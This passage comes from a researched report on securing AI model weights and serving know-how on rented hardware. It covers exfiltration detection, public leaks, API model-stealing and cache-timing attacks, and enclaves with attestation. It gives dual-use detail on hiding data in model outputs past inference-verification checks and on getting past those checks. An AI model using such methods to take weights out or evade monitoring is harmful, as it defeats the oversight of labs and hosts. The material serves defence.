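A lab can also check whether its model's answers contain hidden data. A language model chooses each token partly at random, but the random numbers come from a starting value called a seed. If a trusted machine runs the model again with the same seed, it should nearly always choose the same tokens, so a server that changes tokens to carry a message leaves evidence. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) tested this on models of 3 to 30 billion parameters. On the largest, the check cut the share of traffic that could carry stolen data to less than 0.5%, so a theft that would take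 a day without checks would take more than 200 days.

Some hidden data still gets through, because small differences in how chips do arithmetic can change a token without any attack. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) reports that attackers who use the seed can sometimes send a few hundredths of a bit per token without setting off an alarm within 250 responses. At 0.03 bits per token, 1,000 copies of the example model would together leak 600 kilobits per second, enough to take the 144-gigabyte version in 22 days. The attacker would need to control all 1,000 copies and collect their answers. At the same rate per token, a single copy could leak a decryption key in less than a second.

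#### Many small sites

A small site needs less outgoing capacity, so its limit can be lower, but a thief who has broken into many sites can take a different part of the model from each. A terabyte takes 93 days to send through one 1-megabit-per-second connection, but about two hours through 1,000 of them, with each site sending a gigabyte. Rinberg and colleagues warn that a theft like this could finish before anyone can respond. A flaw shared by all the sites does the most damage in this kind of theft, because it can let the thief into all of them at once.

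The limit on outgoing data also has to be physically secure at every site. Redwood Research describes a data centre with one entrance, thick walls, searches of everyone who leaves and several independent meters on the outgoing cables. A lab might pay for that at three sites, but not for machines at 1,000 farms or on the sides of houses. A limit set on the host's own router doesn't stop the host from stealing the weights, because the host can change the setting or carry out a disk.

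When the work is split between sites, some of them cannot have low limits on outgoing data. A prefill site has to send out whole KV caches, and the 100-gigabit link in the Moonshot AI and Tsinghua study could carry a terabyte in 80 seconds. Traffic at a small site also varies more, so its limit needs more room for busy periods.

### Leaks that became public

In October 2022, intruders broke into the code repositories of NovelAI, a company that sells AI-generated stories and images. Its image model and source code then spread over file-sharing networks. The best-known leaks, including this one, did not come from a host's accelerators.

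Meta's first Llama models leaked in March 2023. Meta was giving the weights to researchers who applied for them, and about a week after the launch someone posted a link to the files on the forum 4chan. In January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu to Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French lab Mistral, confirmed that it was a compressed version of an older Mistral model. He said an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it.

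NovelAI's loss shows why extra copies of weights in less protected places are dangerous. Llama and Miqu leaked after people outside the lab received the weights and, in each case, one of them passed on the file. The same could happen to a model installed on a customer's premises.

All three cases became public because someone posted the files. A state or competitor that stole weights would have good reason to keep them to itself. RAND says the most capable attackers usually stay inside a system for years before anyone finds them. Many of the national-security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the major state attacks they knew of had never become public. If only one theft in ten became public, there would be a 73% chance that three thefts would all stay secret. The lack of a well-known theft from a host is therefore weak evidence that none has happened.

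### What a thief gains

Someone with the example model's weights could run it on 16 rented accelerators for $48 an hour. The lab could not monitor their use, and they could remove the model's safeguards. RAND notes that a thief might be able to work out the architecture from the structure of the weights. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) write in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that the weights can also reveal some of the lab's other methods.

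If a lab hides a different mark in each host's copy of the weights, it may be able to tell which host a stolen copy came from. Brown and colleagues hid a 128-bit message in one layer of a model, long enough to record where and when a lab made the copy. The message took a tenth of a second to compute, and they could still read all of it after further training. They didn't test whether a thief could deliberately remove it. Marking the copies would take a lab very little effort, but it helps only if the lab can examine the stolen weights.

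Besides the weights, a thief who wants to compete with the lab needs thousands of accelerators and well-tuned software to serve millions of users. The stolen model also gets no updates, and if the theft takes a year, the lab may have already replaced the model. These limits matter much less to a state or criminal group that needs only a few copies for its own use.

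## How serving methods leak

A rival with a good model of its own can benefit from another lab's serving methods without taking any weights. These methods also take up much less data than the weights, so egress limits give them almost no protection. If a lab's chip code and settings took up 50 megabytes, a thief could send them through a 1-megabit-per-second egress limit in about seven minutes, compared with 93 days for the example model's weights.

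### What each method is worth

The table shows estimates of how much each main part of serving know-how saves. The figures for number formats and caching are calculations for the example model and the fifty-turn coding session, and the others come from published tests.

| Method | Comparison | Saving per token |
|---|---|---|
| Chip code and engine | DeepSeek R1 on B200s, with two different engines | about 37% |
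| Number formats | Example model's weights in 4 bits instead of 8 | 33% |
| Draft-and-check decoding | With and without it, for 2 and for 64 requests at once | 56% and 17% |
| Batching policy | Some decode steps between prefills, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 59%, with a longer wait |
| Cache policy | No misses, instead of one later turn in ten | 67% |
| Experts spread over many chips | DeepSeek's model on H100s, against a simpler layout | up to 80% |
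| Load balanced between experts | Two servers with spare copies of experts | 1% to 7% |
| Model dimensions | | none directly |

The figure for chip code comes from *Win on TCO* (2026) by LMSYS, the group behind the open-source engine SGLang. At 129 tokens a second per user, AMD's MI355X was 5% cheaper per token than Nvidia's B200 running Nvidia's own engine, and 40% cheaper than the B200 running SGLang. The B200 therefore cost about 37% less per token with Nvidia's better-tuned engine than with SGLang.

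Storing the example model's weights in 4 bits would halve their size to 500 gigabytes. The 16 H200s would then have room for about 765 requests of 32,000 tokens instead of 515, and the cost per million output tokens would fall from $0.68 to $0.46. The 4-bit formats are public, but a lab learns through long testing which layers can use them without making the answers worse, and it keeps that knowledge secret.

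Speculative decoding, in which the large model checks tokens drafted in advance, speeds up generation less as batches grow. *Beyond the Target* (2026) reports a speedup of 2.3 times with 2 simultaneous requests and 1.2 times with 64. In *AgentSpec* (2026), a coding agent using a model with 8 billion parameters ran more than 2.5 times as fast with a single request, but slower than with ordinary decoding once batches exceeded 32. In *Speculative Decoding* (2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues tested several versions on vLLM and found speedups well below the theoretical limit. The number of drafted tokens that the large model accepted varied widely between requests, so much of the skill is in deciding how many tokens to draft and when to stop.

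A trillion-parameter mixture of experts probably still benefits from speculative decoding at larger batch sizes. Each expert handles few tokens even in a large batch, leaving spare arithmetic capacity to check guessed tokens. This may be why Epoch AI estimates an overall gain of 1.6 to 2 times for such a model, which is higher than the small-model tests would suggest.

The first change to the layout of experts saves the most, and later refinements add much less. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports up to five times the output of a simpler layout on the same chips. LMSYS's *Improving DeepEP MoE Load Balance in SGLang with Waterfill and LPLB* (2026) describes a program that raised throughput by 0.8% to 7.3% by choosing, at every layer, which spare copy of a busy expert receives each token.

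A rival that learns the dimensions of a lab's model could use them to estimate what the lab's tokens cost and to plan its own next model. It would save nothing at first, because it can't change the dimensions of a finished model without training a new one.

These savings overlap, so they can't simply be added together. Most are also measured against a system that doesn't use the method at all. A rival that already uses the best open software would gain only as much as the lab's software improves on it, and outsiders don't know how much that is.

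### What renting exposes

The most complete leak would be a copy of the software. A lab packages its serving stack as an image, a file containing everything a machine needs to start the service, and stores it on the host's disks. The settings inside are usually plain text and include the batch limits, number formats and placement of experts. Compiled chip code is harder to read, but a thief can run it unchanged on the same kind of chip. Weight files usually list the size of every matrix, which reveals the model's dimensions.

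Encryption protects the software image and the weights on disk only until the service starts. In a managed model service, the host gets a new copy of the image with every update from the lab.

Labs also deliberately show some of their methods to other companies. When code fails on a chip, the vendor's engineers need to see the operation that went wrong, as Google's engineers did when Anthropic's TPU software dropped the most probable token. That operation can reveal matrix sizes, number formats and the steps the lab is trying to speed up.

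Tuning serving software with a chip vendor's engineers can greatly increase throughput. In June 2025, LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* (2025) reported 7,583 output tokens a second per chip for DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter model. By October, after more work with Nvidia's engineers, LMSYS's *SGLang and NVIDIA Accelerating SemiAnalysis InferenceMAX and GB200 Together* (2025) reported about 13,000, partly thanks to a 4-bit format for the experts. LMSYS and Nvidia published those results, but a lab can ask a vendor's engineers to keep its methods confidential. Even then, the engineers may use what they learned to improve the vendor's general software, which goes to every customer. The vendor has a reason to share these improvements widely because faster software sells more chips.

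A host may learn much about a lab's serving methods without opening any file. Accelerators have performance counters, which record how busy their parts are. *MoEcho* (2025) describes using these counters on an Nvidia A6000 to find how many tokens each expert received, since the chip runs more threads for an expert with more tokens. The attack also found the order in which the experts ran by clearing a small store of recently used memory addresses, then checking which experts' addresses had come back. The paper is about spying on users, but the same readings would show how work is divided among a lab's experts. *NVBleed* (2025) covers attacks through the links between Nvidia GPUs.

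Encrypted network traffic can still reveal a model's dimensions, since encryption hardly changes the size of a message. If a model represents each token as 7,000 8-bit numbers, each copy of a token that it sends to an expert on another server takes about 7,000 bytes. A host could also divide the size of a KV cache sent from prefill to decode by the length of the input to get the cache per token, which is 62 kilobytes in the example model. The lab could disguise these sizes by adding meaningless data, but that would use bandwidth it needs for real traffic.

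Staff who change jobs take methods with them. Even without copying documents, an engineer who has spent a year tuning a lab's model may remember which batch sizes worked and which ideas failed. Every company has this problem, but when a lab rents hardware, engineers at hosts and chip vendors also learn its methods. Some of them may later work for a rival or for another of the host's customers.

### Hosts with and without models of their own

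Hosts that compete with the lab, as Anthropic's four largest do, could use its methods to serve their own models more cheaply. Even without copying those methods, a host that operates a managed service can work out the lab's cost per token, because it knows how many tokens it served and how many machines it used. This would help it price its own model and negotiate its next contract with the lab.

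A neocloud with no model of its own has less use for the methods. It could use them to serve open models more cheaply or pass them to another customer, but it would risk losing a contract that may be a large part of its business. Anthropic's contract, for example, accounts for about 43% of everything Nscale has signed. A small host has less money to spend on security, so an intruder or a departing engineer is the more likely source of a leak. A large competitor usually has better defences but a stronger motive to take the methods.

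### What outsiders can learn through the public interface

Some details leak even if the lab owns every machine, because anyone with an account can send the model requests. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the hidden dimension of several OpenAI models this way. The hidden dimension is the length of the list of numbers that represents a token inside the model. The last layer turns this list into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

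scores = W × hidden state

The matrix W, which produces the model's list of scores for every possible next token, has one row per token in the vocabulary and h columns, where h is the hidden dimension. Even if the vocabulary contains 100,000 tokens, the lists of scores can vary in only h independent ways. An attacker who collects more than h lists can find h by counting those ways with singular value decomposition, a standard calculation. When researchers tested this on an open model with a hidden dimension of 2,048, the count stopped rising at 2,048 however many more requests they sent.

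OpenAI's interface showed probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it let users raise the scores of tokens they chose. Carlini and colleagues raised four tokens at a time into the top five, along with the same reference token each time, and combined the results to reconstruct the full lists of probabilities.

| Model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of recovering the last layer |
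|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed all five dimensions and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. OpenAI and Google, whose PaLM-2 model was also vulnerable, then changed their interfaces to prevent the attack or make it more expensive. One defence the researchers proposed is to refuse requests that both adjust scores and ask for probabilities, because the attack costs ten times as much without that combination.

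With a hidden dimension of 7,000 and a vocabulary of 160,000, the last layer would contain 1.1 billion of the example model's trillion parameters, or about 0.1%. The attack also leaves the layer multiplied by an unknown h × h matrix, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach the layers below. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) shows that the recovered data can reveal a narrow layer just beneath the last one.

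Response times can also reveal whether a provider caches prompts. In September and October 2024, Gu, Li and colleagues sent 17 providers prompts of 5,000 random letters (*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, 2025). They compared 250 response times for prompts that largely repeated an earlier one with 250 for entirely new prompts. If responses to the repeated prompts were faster by more than chance could explain, the provider was using a cache. A test on a chat model cost at most $8.44.

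Gu and colleagues found caching at eight providers, seven of which shared a cache between customers. On those seven services, a customer could in principle check whether someone else had recently sent a particular text. *CacheProbe* (2026), which audits services that pass requests on to other providers, describes how an attacker could rebuild an unknown prompt one token at a time. Gu's team had tried something similar and failed, because they couldn't reliably tell when one more token was cached.

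The timings revealed some of OpenAI's methods. Its text-embedding-3-small, a model that turns text into numbers for uses such as search, answered faster even when only the beginning of a text matched an earlier one. This is possible only if the model processes each token without using later ones, so it had to have a "decoder-only" design, which OpenAI had not disclosed. Answers from the cache also differed very slightly from normal ones, perhaps because OpenAI stored the cache at lower precision. The researchers had to send a text 25 times before they could detect caching, which suggests that the service spread requests over servers with separate caches.

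Gu and colleagues reported their results to the providers in October 2024. At least five made changes, such as no longer sharing caches between organisations, and OpenAI fixed the fault in its embedding model. Separating customers' caches protects their prompts but doesn't hide the model's design, because an attacker can still time their own repeated requests. To hide the design, a provider would have to turn off caching or delay cached answers. Caching with a delay would still save machine time, but users would lose the extra speed.

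These attacks reveal a few details about a model, some of them uncertain. A host that can read the lab's files could get the exact dimensions, number formats and cache settings in minutes.

Distillation, which means training a rival model on the answers of a lab's model, is a separate threat from those created by renting hardware. Any customer can attempt it, even if the lab owns all its machines. The rival gets a model that behaves similarly, but still has to work out how to serve it cheaply.

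### The Linwei Ding case

The best-documented theft of this kind of knowledge was by a company's own employee. Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to the US Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to his personal Google Cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer. By then he had founded a start-up in China and told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

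The documents described Google's TPU and GPU systems, the software that lets the chips communicate, and the software that coordinates thousands of them to train and run models. They also covered a custom network card. Prosecutors counted 105 of the documents as trade secrets, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that Google meant some of the chip designs to give it an edge over Amazon and Microsoft in cloud computing.

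In January 2026, a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August, the judge threw out the espionage counts, finding too little evidence that Ding intended or knew he would benefit the Chinese government. The judge upheld the trade-secret convictions but called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

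On 1 September, the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Each trade-secret count carried up to ten years. The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage counts, and the State Department sanctioned Ding's company and four others in October (ABC News, 2026, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*). Ding is appealing his conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

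Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reports that Ding's lawyer told the jury Ding never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents. The case therefore gives little idea of what Google's methods would be worth to a working competitor. It is also weak evidence about rented hardware, because Ding took the secrets from his own employer. But an engineer at a hosting company with similar access to a lab's files could also take them.

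### How long a secret stays valuable

Keeping serving methods secret would matter little if competitors soon found or published the same methods, and open software has caught up quickly. By May 2025, about two months after DeepSeek described its serving system, SGLang nearly matched that system's throughput. It produced 22,300 output tokens a second on each server of eight H100s, at a cost of $0.20 per million output tokens. vLLM later reached 2,200 tokens a second per H200, somewhat above the average DeepSeek got from its own, weaker chips.

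Even a very large company's private engine may be only slightly faster than the best open one. *RTP-LLM* (2026) describes the engine that Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, built for its own services. In Alibaba's test on DeepSeek V3 with speculative decoding, that engine produced 188 tokens a second, against 168 for vLLM and 76 for SGLang, which are both open engines. A customer using vLLM would have generated tokens only about 11% more slowly.

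However, DeepSeek had explained its methods and published some of the code. The two months SGLang took show how fast engineers can copy a method they have read about, and discovering a secret one may take much longer. Nobody can measure that delay from public evidence, because it doesn't include the methods that stay secret.

A rough calculation shows how much the delay matters. Suppose a method cuts serving costs by a share s, and the part of this advantage that a rival hasn't yet matched halves every h months. If the method leaks on its first day, the rival saves

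value of the leak = s × C × h ÷ 0.69

where C is the rival's monthly serving bill and 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. Anthropic's compute bill in the third quarter of 2026 was about $10 billion. If 27% of it went to serving customers, as in the first half of the year, C was about $0.9 billion. The table uses that figure for a rival of the same size.

| Half-life of the lead | Method saves 5% | Method saves 20% | Method saves 40% |
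|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $0.07bn | $0.26bn | $0.52bn |
| 3 months | $0.19bn | $0.78bn | $1.6bn |
| 6 months | $0.39bn | $1.6bn | $3.1bn |
| 12 months | $0.78bn | $3.1bn | $6.2bn |

A lead of a few months can therefore be worth billions of dollars, but only if the method cuts serving costs a lot. Most single improvements, such as better load balancing across experts, are worth far less. AI that writes good chip code would make these leads even shorter.

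The lab's loss could also be smaller than the rival's gain, because the lab keeps its own savings after a leak. It loses money only if the rival uses the method to win customers or force prices down. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, serving costs would equal about 16% of revenue, so cutting them by 20% would let a similar rival lower its prices by only about 3%.

The rival would gain more if it were short of machines. A 20% saving in computing per request lets the same hardware serve 25% more requests. For a company with $17 billion in quarterly revenue and customers waiting for capacity, that could bring in up to about $4 billion more each quarter at the same prices.

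A lab can also keep a new method away from hosts it doesn't trust, though it will then run less efficiently there. Suppose a method saves 20%, the lead it gives has a half-life of three months, and the lab withholds it for six months from a host that serves a tenth of the lab's traffic. Withholding it costs about $108 million and keeps up to $585 million of savings from a rival. Even if the lab counts all of the rival's gain as its own loss, withholding the method is worthwhile only if the chance of a leak at that host is above 18%. For a host with a hundredth of the traffic, the threshold is under 2%. A lab could therefore reasonably keep its newest methods from its smallest hosts but use them at the largest, although the largest are mostly its competitors.

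## Hardware enclaves and attestation

Encrypting the weights on disk doesn't protect them once the model is running, but enclaves are meant to. The processor blocks access to the enclave's memory from outside, even by the host's administrators and the software that the lab's software runs on. The hardware can also produce an attestation, a signed statement that identifies the code running inside the enclave. A lab can check the attestation before it releases the key to its weights.

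### From encrypted weights to a running model

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular) and Anthropic, sets out a detailed design. The design assumes an attacker who controls everything outside the enclave, including the host's servers, storage and network.

The lab first encrypts the weights and the model's architecture. For the example model, this produces a 32-byte key and a terabyte of unreadable data, which the lab can leave in the host's ordinary storage. The lab then encrypts that key with a second key, which stays inside a key service.

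Next, the lab prepares the program that will run in the enclave. The program fetches the weights, decrypts them, loads them and answers requests. The host can read this program before it starts, so the lab must not put any secrets in it.

When the machine starts, the hardware computes a hash of each piece of software as it loads, from the firmware up to the lab's program. Together these hashes are called the measurement, and changing even one byte of the software changes it. The enclave then creates a new pair of keys, one public and one private, and obtains an attestation:

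attestation = chip's signature on (measurement, enclave's public key, one-time number)

Whoever checks the attestation supplies the one-time number, which prevents an attacker from reusing an old attestation. According to perfectforward's *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an audit found that attestations in Meta's private AI service for WhatsApp lacked this protection. Meta has since fixed the flaw.

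The key service checks the signature against the chip maker's certificates and checks that the measurement matches a program the lab has approved. If both checks succeed, the service encrypts the key that decrypts the weights with the enclave's public key and sends the encrypted key back. The host relays this message but can't read it, because only the enclave has the private key.

The enclave can now decrypt the weights and pass them to the accelerators. With Nvidia GPUs, this requires one enclave on the CPU and another on the GPU. The CPU encrypts the weights again before sending them to the GPU, which decrypts them in memory that the rest of the machine can't read. A lab can also connect an accelerator without an enclave to the CPU's enclave, but the weights then travel between the two chips unencrypted.

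In this mode, the GPU turns off its debugging tools and some of its timing and profiling features. That should hinder a host that wants to learn how the lab divides work among a model's experts. The lab's engineers also can't use those tools to tune their code on the protected machines.

The example model's 16 accelerators exchange results in every layer, so the links between them need protection too. Pattern Labs and Anthropic don't cover those links in their design. Nvidia's H100 generation doesn't encrypt them, but its newer Blackwell chips, such as the B200 and B300, do.

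### Releasing the key and taking it back

The lab has three places to put the key service.

| Location | Advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The host's own key service | It often supports enclaves already | The host, or someone who takes over the lab's cloud account, can change the rules |
| A machine the lab owns | The host has no control over it | The lab has to build it securely and check attestations correctly |
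| Inside an enclave | The key never leaves protected memory | It is difficult to build, and a flaw in the enclave exposes the key |

With the host's key service, someone who steals an administrator's login could give themselves access to the weights by editing one policy. RAND's two highest security levels effectively require the last option.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic also suggest keeping the key service offline except when a machine needs a key, at least for especially dangerous models. This works best for small deployments, which need keys less often. If a lab ran 1,000 copies of the example model and each restarted once a month, the lab would have to release a key about every 43 minutes.

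Once an enclave has the key, it could keep running the model after the lab's contract with the host ends. The Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard that the confidential-computing company OPAQUE released in September 2026, lets the lab withdraw permission. Much of the demand comes from customers who want to run a lab's model on infrastructure they control, according to *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026).

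The manifest is a file that identifies the weights and lists the programs that may unlock them. The lab and whoever runs the key service both sign it. After receiving the key, the enclave must renew its permission at set intervals. If it can't, it must stop serving the model and erase the key. The lab depends on the enclave's program to do this, and the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, written by an OPAQUE executive, warns that a software demonstration can't establish that the key has been erased from memory.

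OPAQUE's public demonstration ran in an ordinary Python process, with synthetic attestations and a placeholder key. It released the key to an approved program and refused it to a changed one. The standard's 91 tests also passed, but they used synthetic certificates and didn't check a GPU's signatures. These public tests support the standard's logic, but the only evidence that it works on real hardware comes from OPAQUE, which sells it. The company says it has run the full exchange on an H100 and on AMD and Intel servers at two large clouds.

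### Who the lab still has to trust

The chip maker designs the barrier around the enclave and certifies the keys that sign attestations. A flaw in either can defeat the enclave's protection. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan server processors that extracted a secret from which the chip derives its attestation keys. Someone who has that secret can forge attestations without repeating the attack.

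The lab also relies on some software it can't check. On servers with eight B300s, a program run by the host decides which GPUs can communicate through the switches between them. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) points out that a customer's attestation covers neither this program nor the routes it sets up. Yin and Wang work at Phala, a host that sells enclave services, so they have little reason to exaggerate this gap.

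Mistakes in the lab's own program may be the most likely cause of a leak. An attestation identifies a program but doesn't show that it is safe. If an approved program has a function that exports the weights, that function will still work inside an enclave. The lab also has to protect its build computers, because an intruder there could add such a function before the lab approves the program.

Updates create another risk. If the lab fixes a flaw but leaves the old program on the approved list, an attacker can start the old version, obtain the key and use the flaw. A lab with a dozen hosts has to remove old versions from every key service's approved list, even if some hosts are slow to install the new one.

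### Hiding weights from the host and prompts from the lab

An enclave can protect the lab's weights, the user's prompts or both. The host should not see the weights, and a user may not want the lab to see the prompts. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat protecting weights and protecting prompts as separate aims because they require different checks by different people.

A lab could let the host decrypt users' requests at the edge of its network and pass them to an enclave that contains the weights. The host couldn't copy the weights, but it would see every prompt and answer, so it could collect the answers for distillation. To prevent this, the user's computer has to check the enclave's attestation and encrypt the prompt so that only the enclave can read it.

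Cohere, a Canadian lab, started offering this kind of protection in September 2026. Its Model Vault service gives each customer a separate deployment on Nvidia GPUs and Intel or AMD processors. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports Cohere's claim that neither it nor the cloud provider can read customers' data. Each answer comes with an attestation report, but it is unclear whether the hardware is checked for every request or only when the machine starts. Cohere charges nothing extra for the protection.

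Cohere also plans to publish its full serving stack so that auditors can confirm that it doesn't record prompts. A lab that competes on cost would give away much of its serving know-how by doing this. A lab that only wants to protect its weights doesn't have to show users its serving program, but the host can still copy the program before it starts.

A lab could encrypt the tuned chip code together with the weights and have a small public program unlock both. The host would then see only the small program. But users would have to trust the hidden code with their prompts, so this suits a lab that wants protection from its host better than one that promises to keep users' prompts private even from itself.

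### How much enclaves slow a model down

Enclaves barely slow the GPU's arithmetic. Yin and Wang measured large matrix multiplications on a B300 at 99.8% of normal speed. The delays come mainly from encrypting data sent between the CPU and GPU and between GPUs.

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found that each command from the CPU to a B200 took about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. They work at Confidential.ai, which gives them a commercial interest in low figures. For a single GPU, their results fit a simple formula:

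added time per decode step = commands per step × 12 microseconds

vLLM sent about 185 commands per step when running a 9-billion-parameter model with 8 requests at once. This added 2.3 milliseconds to a step that normally took 4.5, and output fell by a third. The same delay would add only about 9% to the example model's 26-millisecond step. Software can also bundle many commands into one, which nearly eliminated the delay in a synthetic test.

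Three papers measured the total effect. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) compared Intel processors with one H100. *Mind the Trust Gap* (Biderman, Narayan and Ré) tested three sizes of model on an H100, and *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) tested an H100 rented from Google's cloud. The table gives each loss as a share of normal throughput.

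| Hardware | Model | Setting | Loss | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel CPU, one socket | Llama 2 | Batch of 6, 1,024 tokens in, 128 out | 5% to 11% | Chrapek and colleagues |
| 1 H100 | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | Various batches and input lengths | 4% to 8% | Chrapek and colleagues |
| 1 H100 | 3 billion | Average over batches of 1 to 128 | 22% | Biderman and colleagues |
| 1 H100 | 32 billion | Average over batches of 1 to 128 | 0.3% | Biderman and colleagues |
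| 1 H100 | Mistral, 7 billion | 10 requests a second | 15% | Wang and colleagues |
| 1 H100 | Qwen3, 30 billion, 3 billion active | 5 requests a second | 17% | Wang and colleagues |
| 1 B300 | Qwen3.6, 27 billion | 128 requests at once, default software | 21% | Yin and Wang |
| 1 B200 | Qwen3, 8 billion | 16 to 64 requests at once, default software | 34% to 39% | Asad and Grunseid |
| 1 B200 | Qwen2.5, 72 billion | Up to 32 requests at once, modified software | under 1% | Asad and Grunseid |
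| 4 B200s | MiniMax M2.7, 229 billion | 32 requests at once, 1,024 tokens in, 2,048 out | 1.5% | Asad and Grunseid |
| 8 B200s | MiniMax M2.7, 229 billion | The same | about 3% | Asad and Grunseid |

The losses depend more on software and on how long each step takes than on the size of the model. Biderman and colleagues found almost no loss with a 32-billion-parameter model, while Wang and colleagues found a 17% loss with a 30-billion-parameter model. A likely reason is that the second model uses only 3 billion of its parameters for each token, so its steps are short and a fixed delay takes up more of each one. Faster chips also shorten the steps, and in one comparison the loss with the same software was about 10% on a slower Blackwell chip and 26% on a B300.

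Much of the slowdown on a single GPU comes from a scheduling method that normally saves time by copying finished tokens out while the GPU starts its next step. In confidential mode, those copies delay the work. When Yin and Wang turned the method off on a B300, the confidential machine was only about 1% slower than an ordinary machine that also had it off. It was still 9% slower than an ordinary machine with the method on, which is the fairer comparison for a lab choosing between the two.

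When several GPUs run one model, the performance loss is larger for short answers. On eight B200s, it was about 14% for answers of 256 tokens and 10% for 512, because prefill sends a lot of encrypted data between the chips. The median answer in AgentX has 444 tokens, so the loss for coding agents might be closer to 10% than 3%.

Slow cache loading also affects agents more. Yin and Wang measured transfers into an H200 at 10 gigabytes per second in confidential mode, compared with 55 normally. The 7.4-gigabyte cache at the end of the fifty-turn coding session would take 0.74 seconds to load instead of 0.13. That is still faster than recomputing it, which would take eight H200s about 2.1 seconds.

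Starting a new copy of the model can take much longer if the lab doesn't adapt its software. Yin and Wang loaded a model of about 63 gigabytes, roughly what each chip in the example holds, into one B300 in confidential mode. This took 287 seconds with vLLM's default method and 8.4 seconds with their own loader, which opens several encrypted channels in advance.

#### The cost for a fleet

If a slowdown reduces output by a share s, the cost per token rises by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − s). At $3 an hour per chip, a lab running the example model on 16,000 accelerators would have to rent this much more hardware to keep up the same output:

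| Loss of throughput | Extra accelerators | Extra rent per year | Cost per million tokens, from $0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 495 | $13 million | $0.69 |
| 15% | 2,824 | $74 million | $0.78 |
| 25% | 5,333 | $140 million | $0.89 |

If a theft of the weights would cost the lab $1 billion, enclaves would be worth a 3% slowdown provided they lowered the yearly chance of theft by at least 1.3 percentage points. With a 15% slowdown, they would have to lower it by at least 7.4 points. A lab that tunes its software well therefore has a much stronger case for using them.

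#### Models that need many chips

These tests used at most eight GPUs, all in one server. The example model needs two servers of H200s, and confidential mode blocks the usual direct transfers between GPUs and the network. Chrapek and colleagues cite a limit of 3 gigabytes per second between confidential machines, compared with 40 between ordinary ones. At those speeds, moving the cache for 100,000 tokens from a prefill server to a decode server would take about 2 seconds instead of 0.16.

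Newer chips make this easier to avoid. Eight B300s have about as much memory as the example's 16 H200s, so one server could hold the whole model and exchange data only over encrypted links. But the lab would lose the savings from a larger installation. In the earlier calculation, doubling the example's 16 chips cut the cost per token by a third, far more than the 3% that Asad and Grunseid measured for encryption. Future hardware that lets network cards and GPUs exchange encrypted data directly should reduce this problem.

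There seem to be no comparable public figures for TPUs or Trainium. Google's Private AI Compute service runs on TPUs, so Google has some form of protection for them, but it has published few details. *EnclaveX* (2026) mentions only Nvidia's and Graphcore's chips when it describes enclaves on accelerators. Amazon designed the system beneath its virtual machines to keep its staff from reading customers' data, and an outside company reviewed that design. A lab that serves one model on Nvidia's chips, TPUs and Trainium will therefore have different protections at different hosts.

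CPUs are a realistic alternative only for small models. Chrapek and colleagues found that, for single requests to a 7-billion-parameter model, a confidential H100 cost up to twice as much per token as a confidential CPU. At a batch size of 128, the costs were about equal. On a server with two CPU sockets, Intel's newer kind of enclave reduced throughput by 12% to 24%.

### Physical attacks on enclave memory

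In 2025, researchers published three attacks that used cheap devices, placed between a server's processor and its main memory, to break enclaves. Each attack requires someone to open the server and insert the device.

| Attack | Type of memory | Enclaves affected | Equipment cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | Intel SGX | up to $1,000 |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | under €50 |
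| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | under $1,000 |

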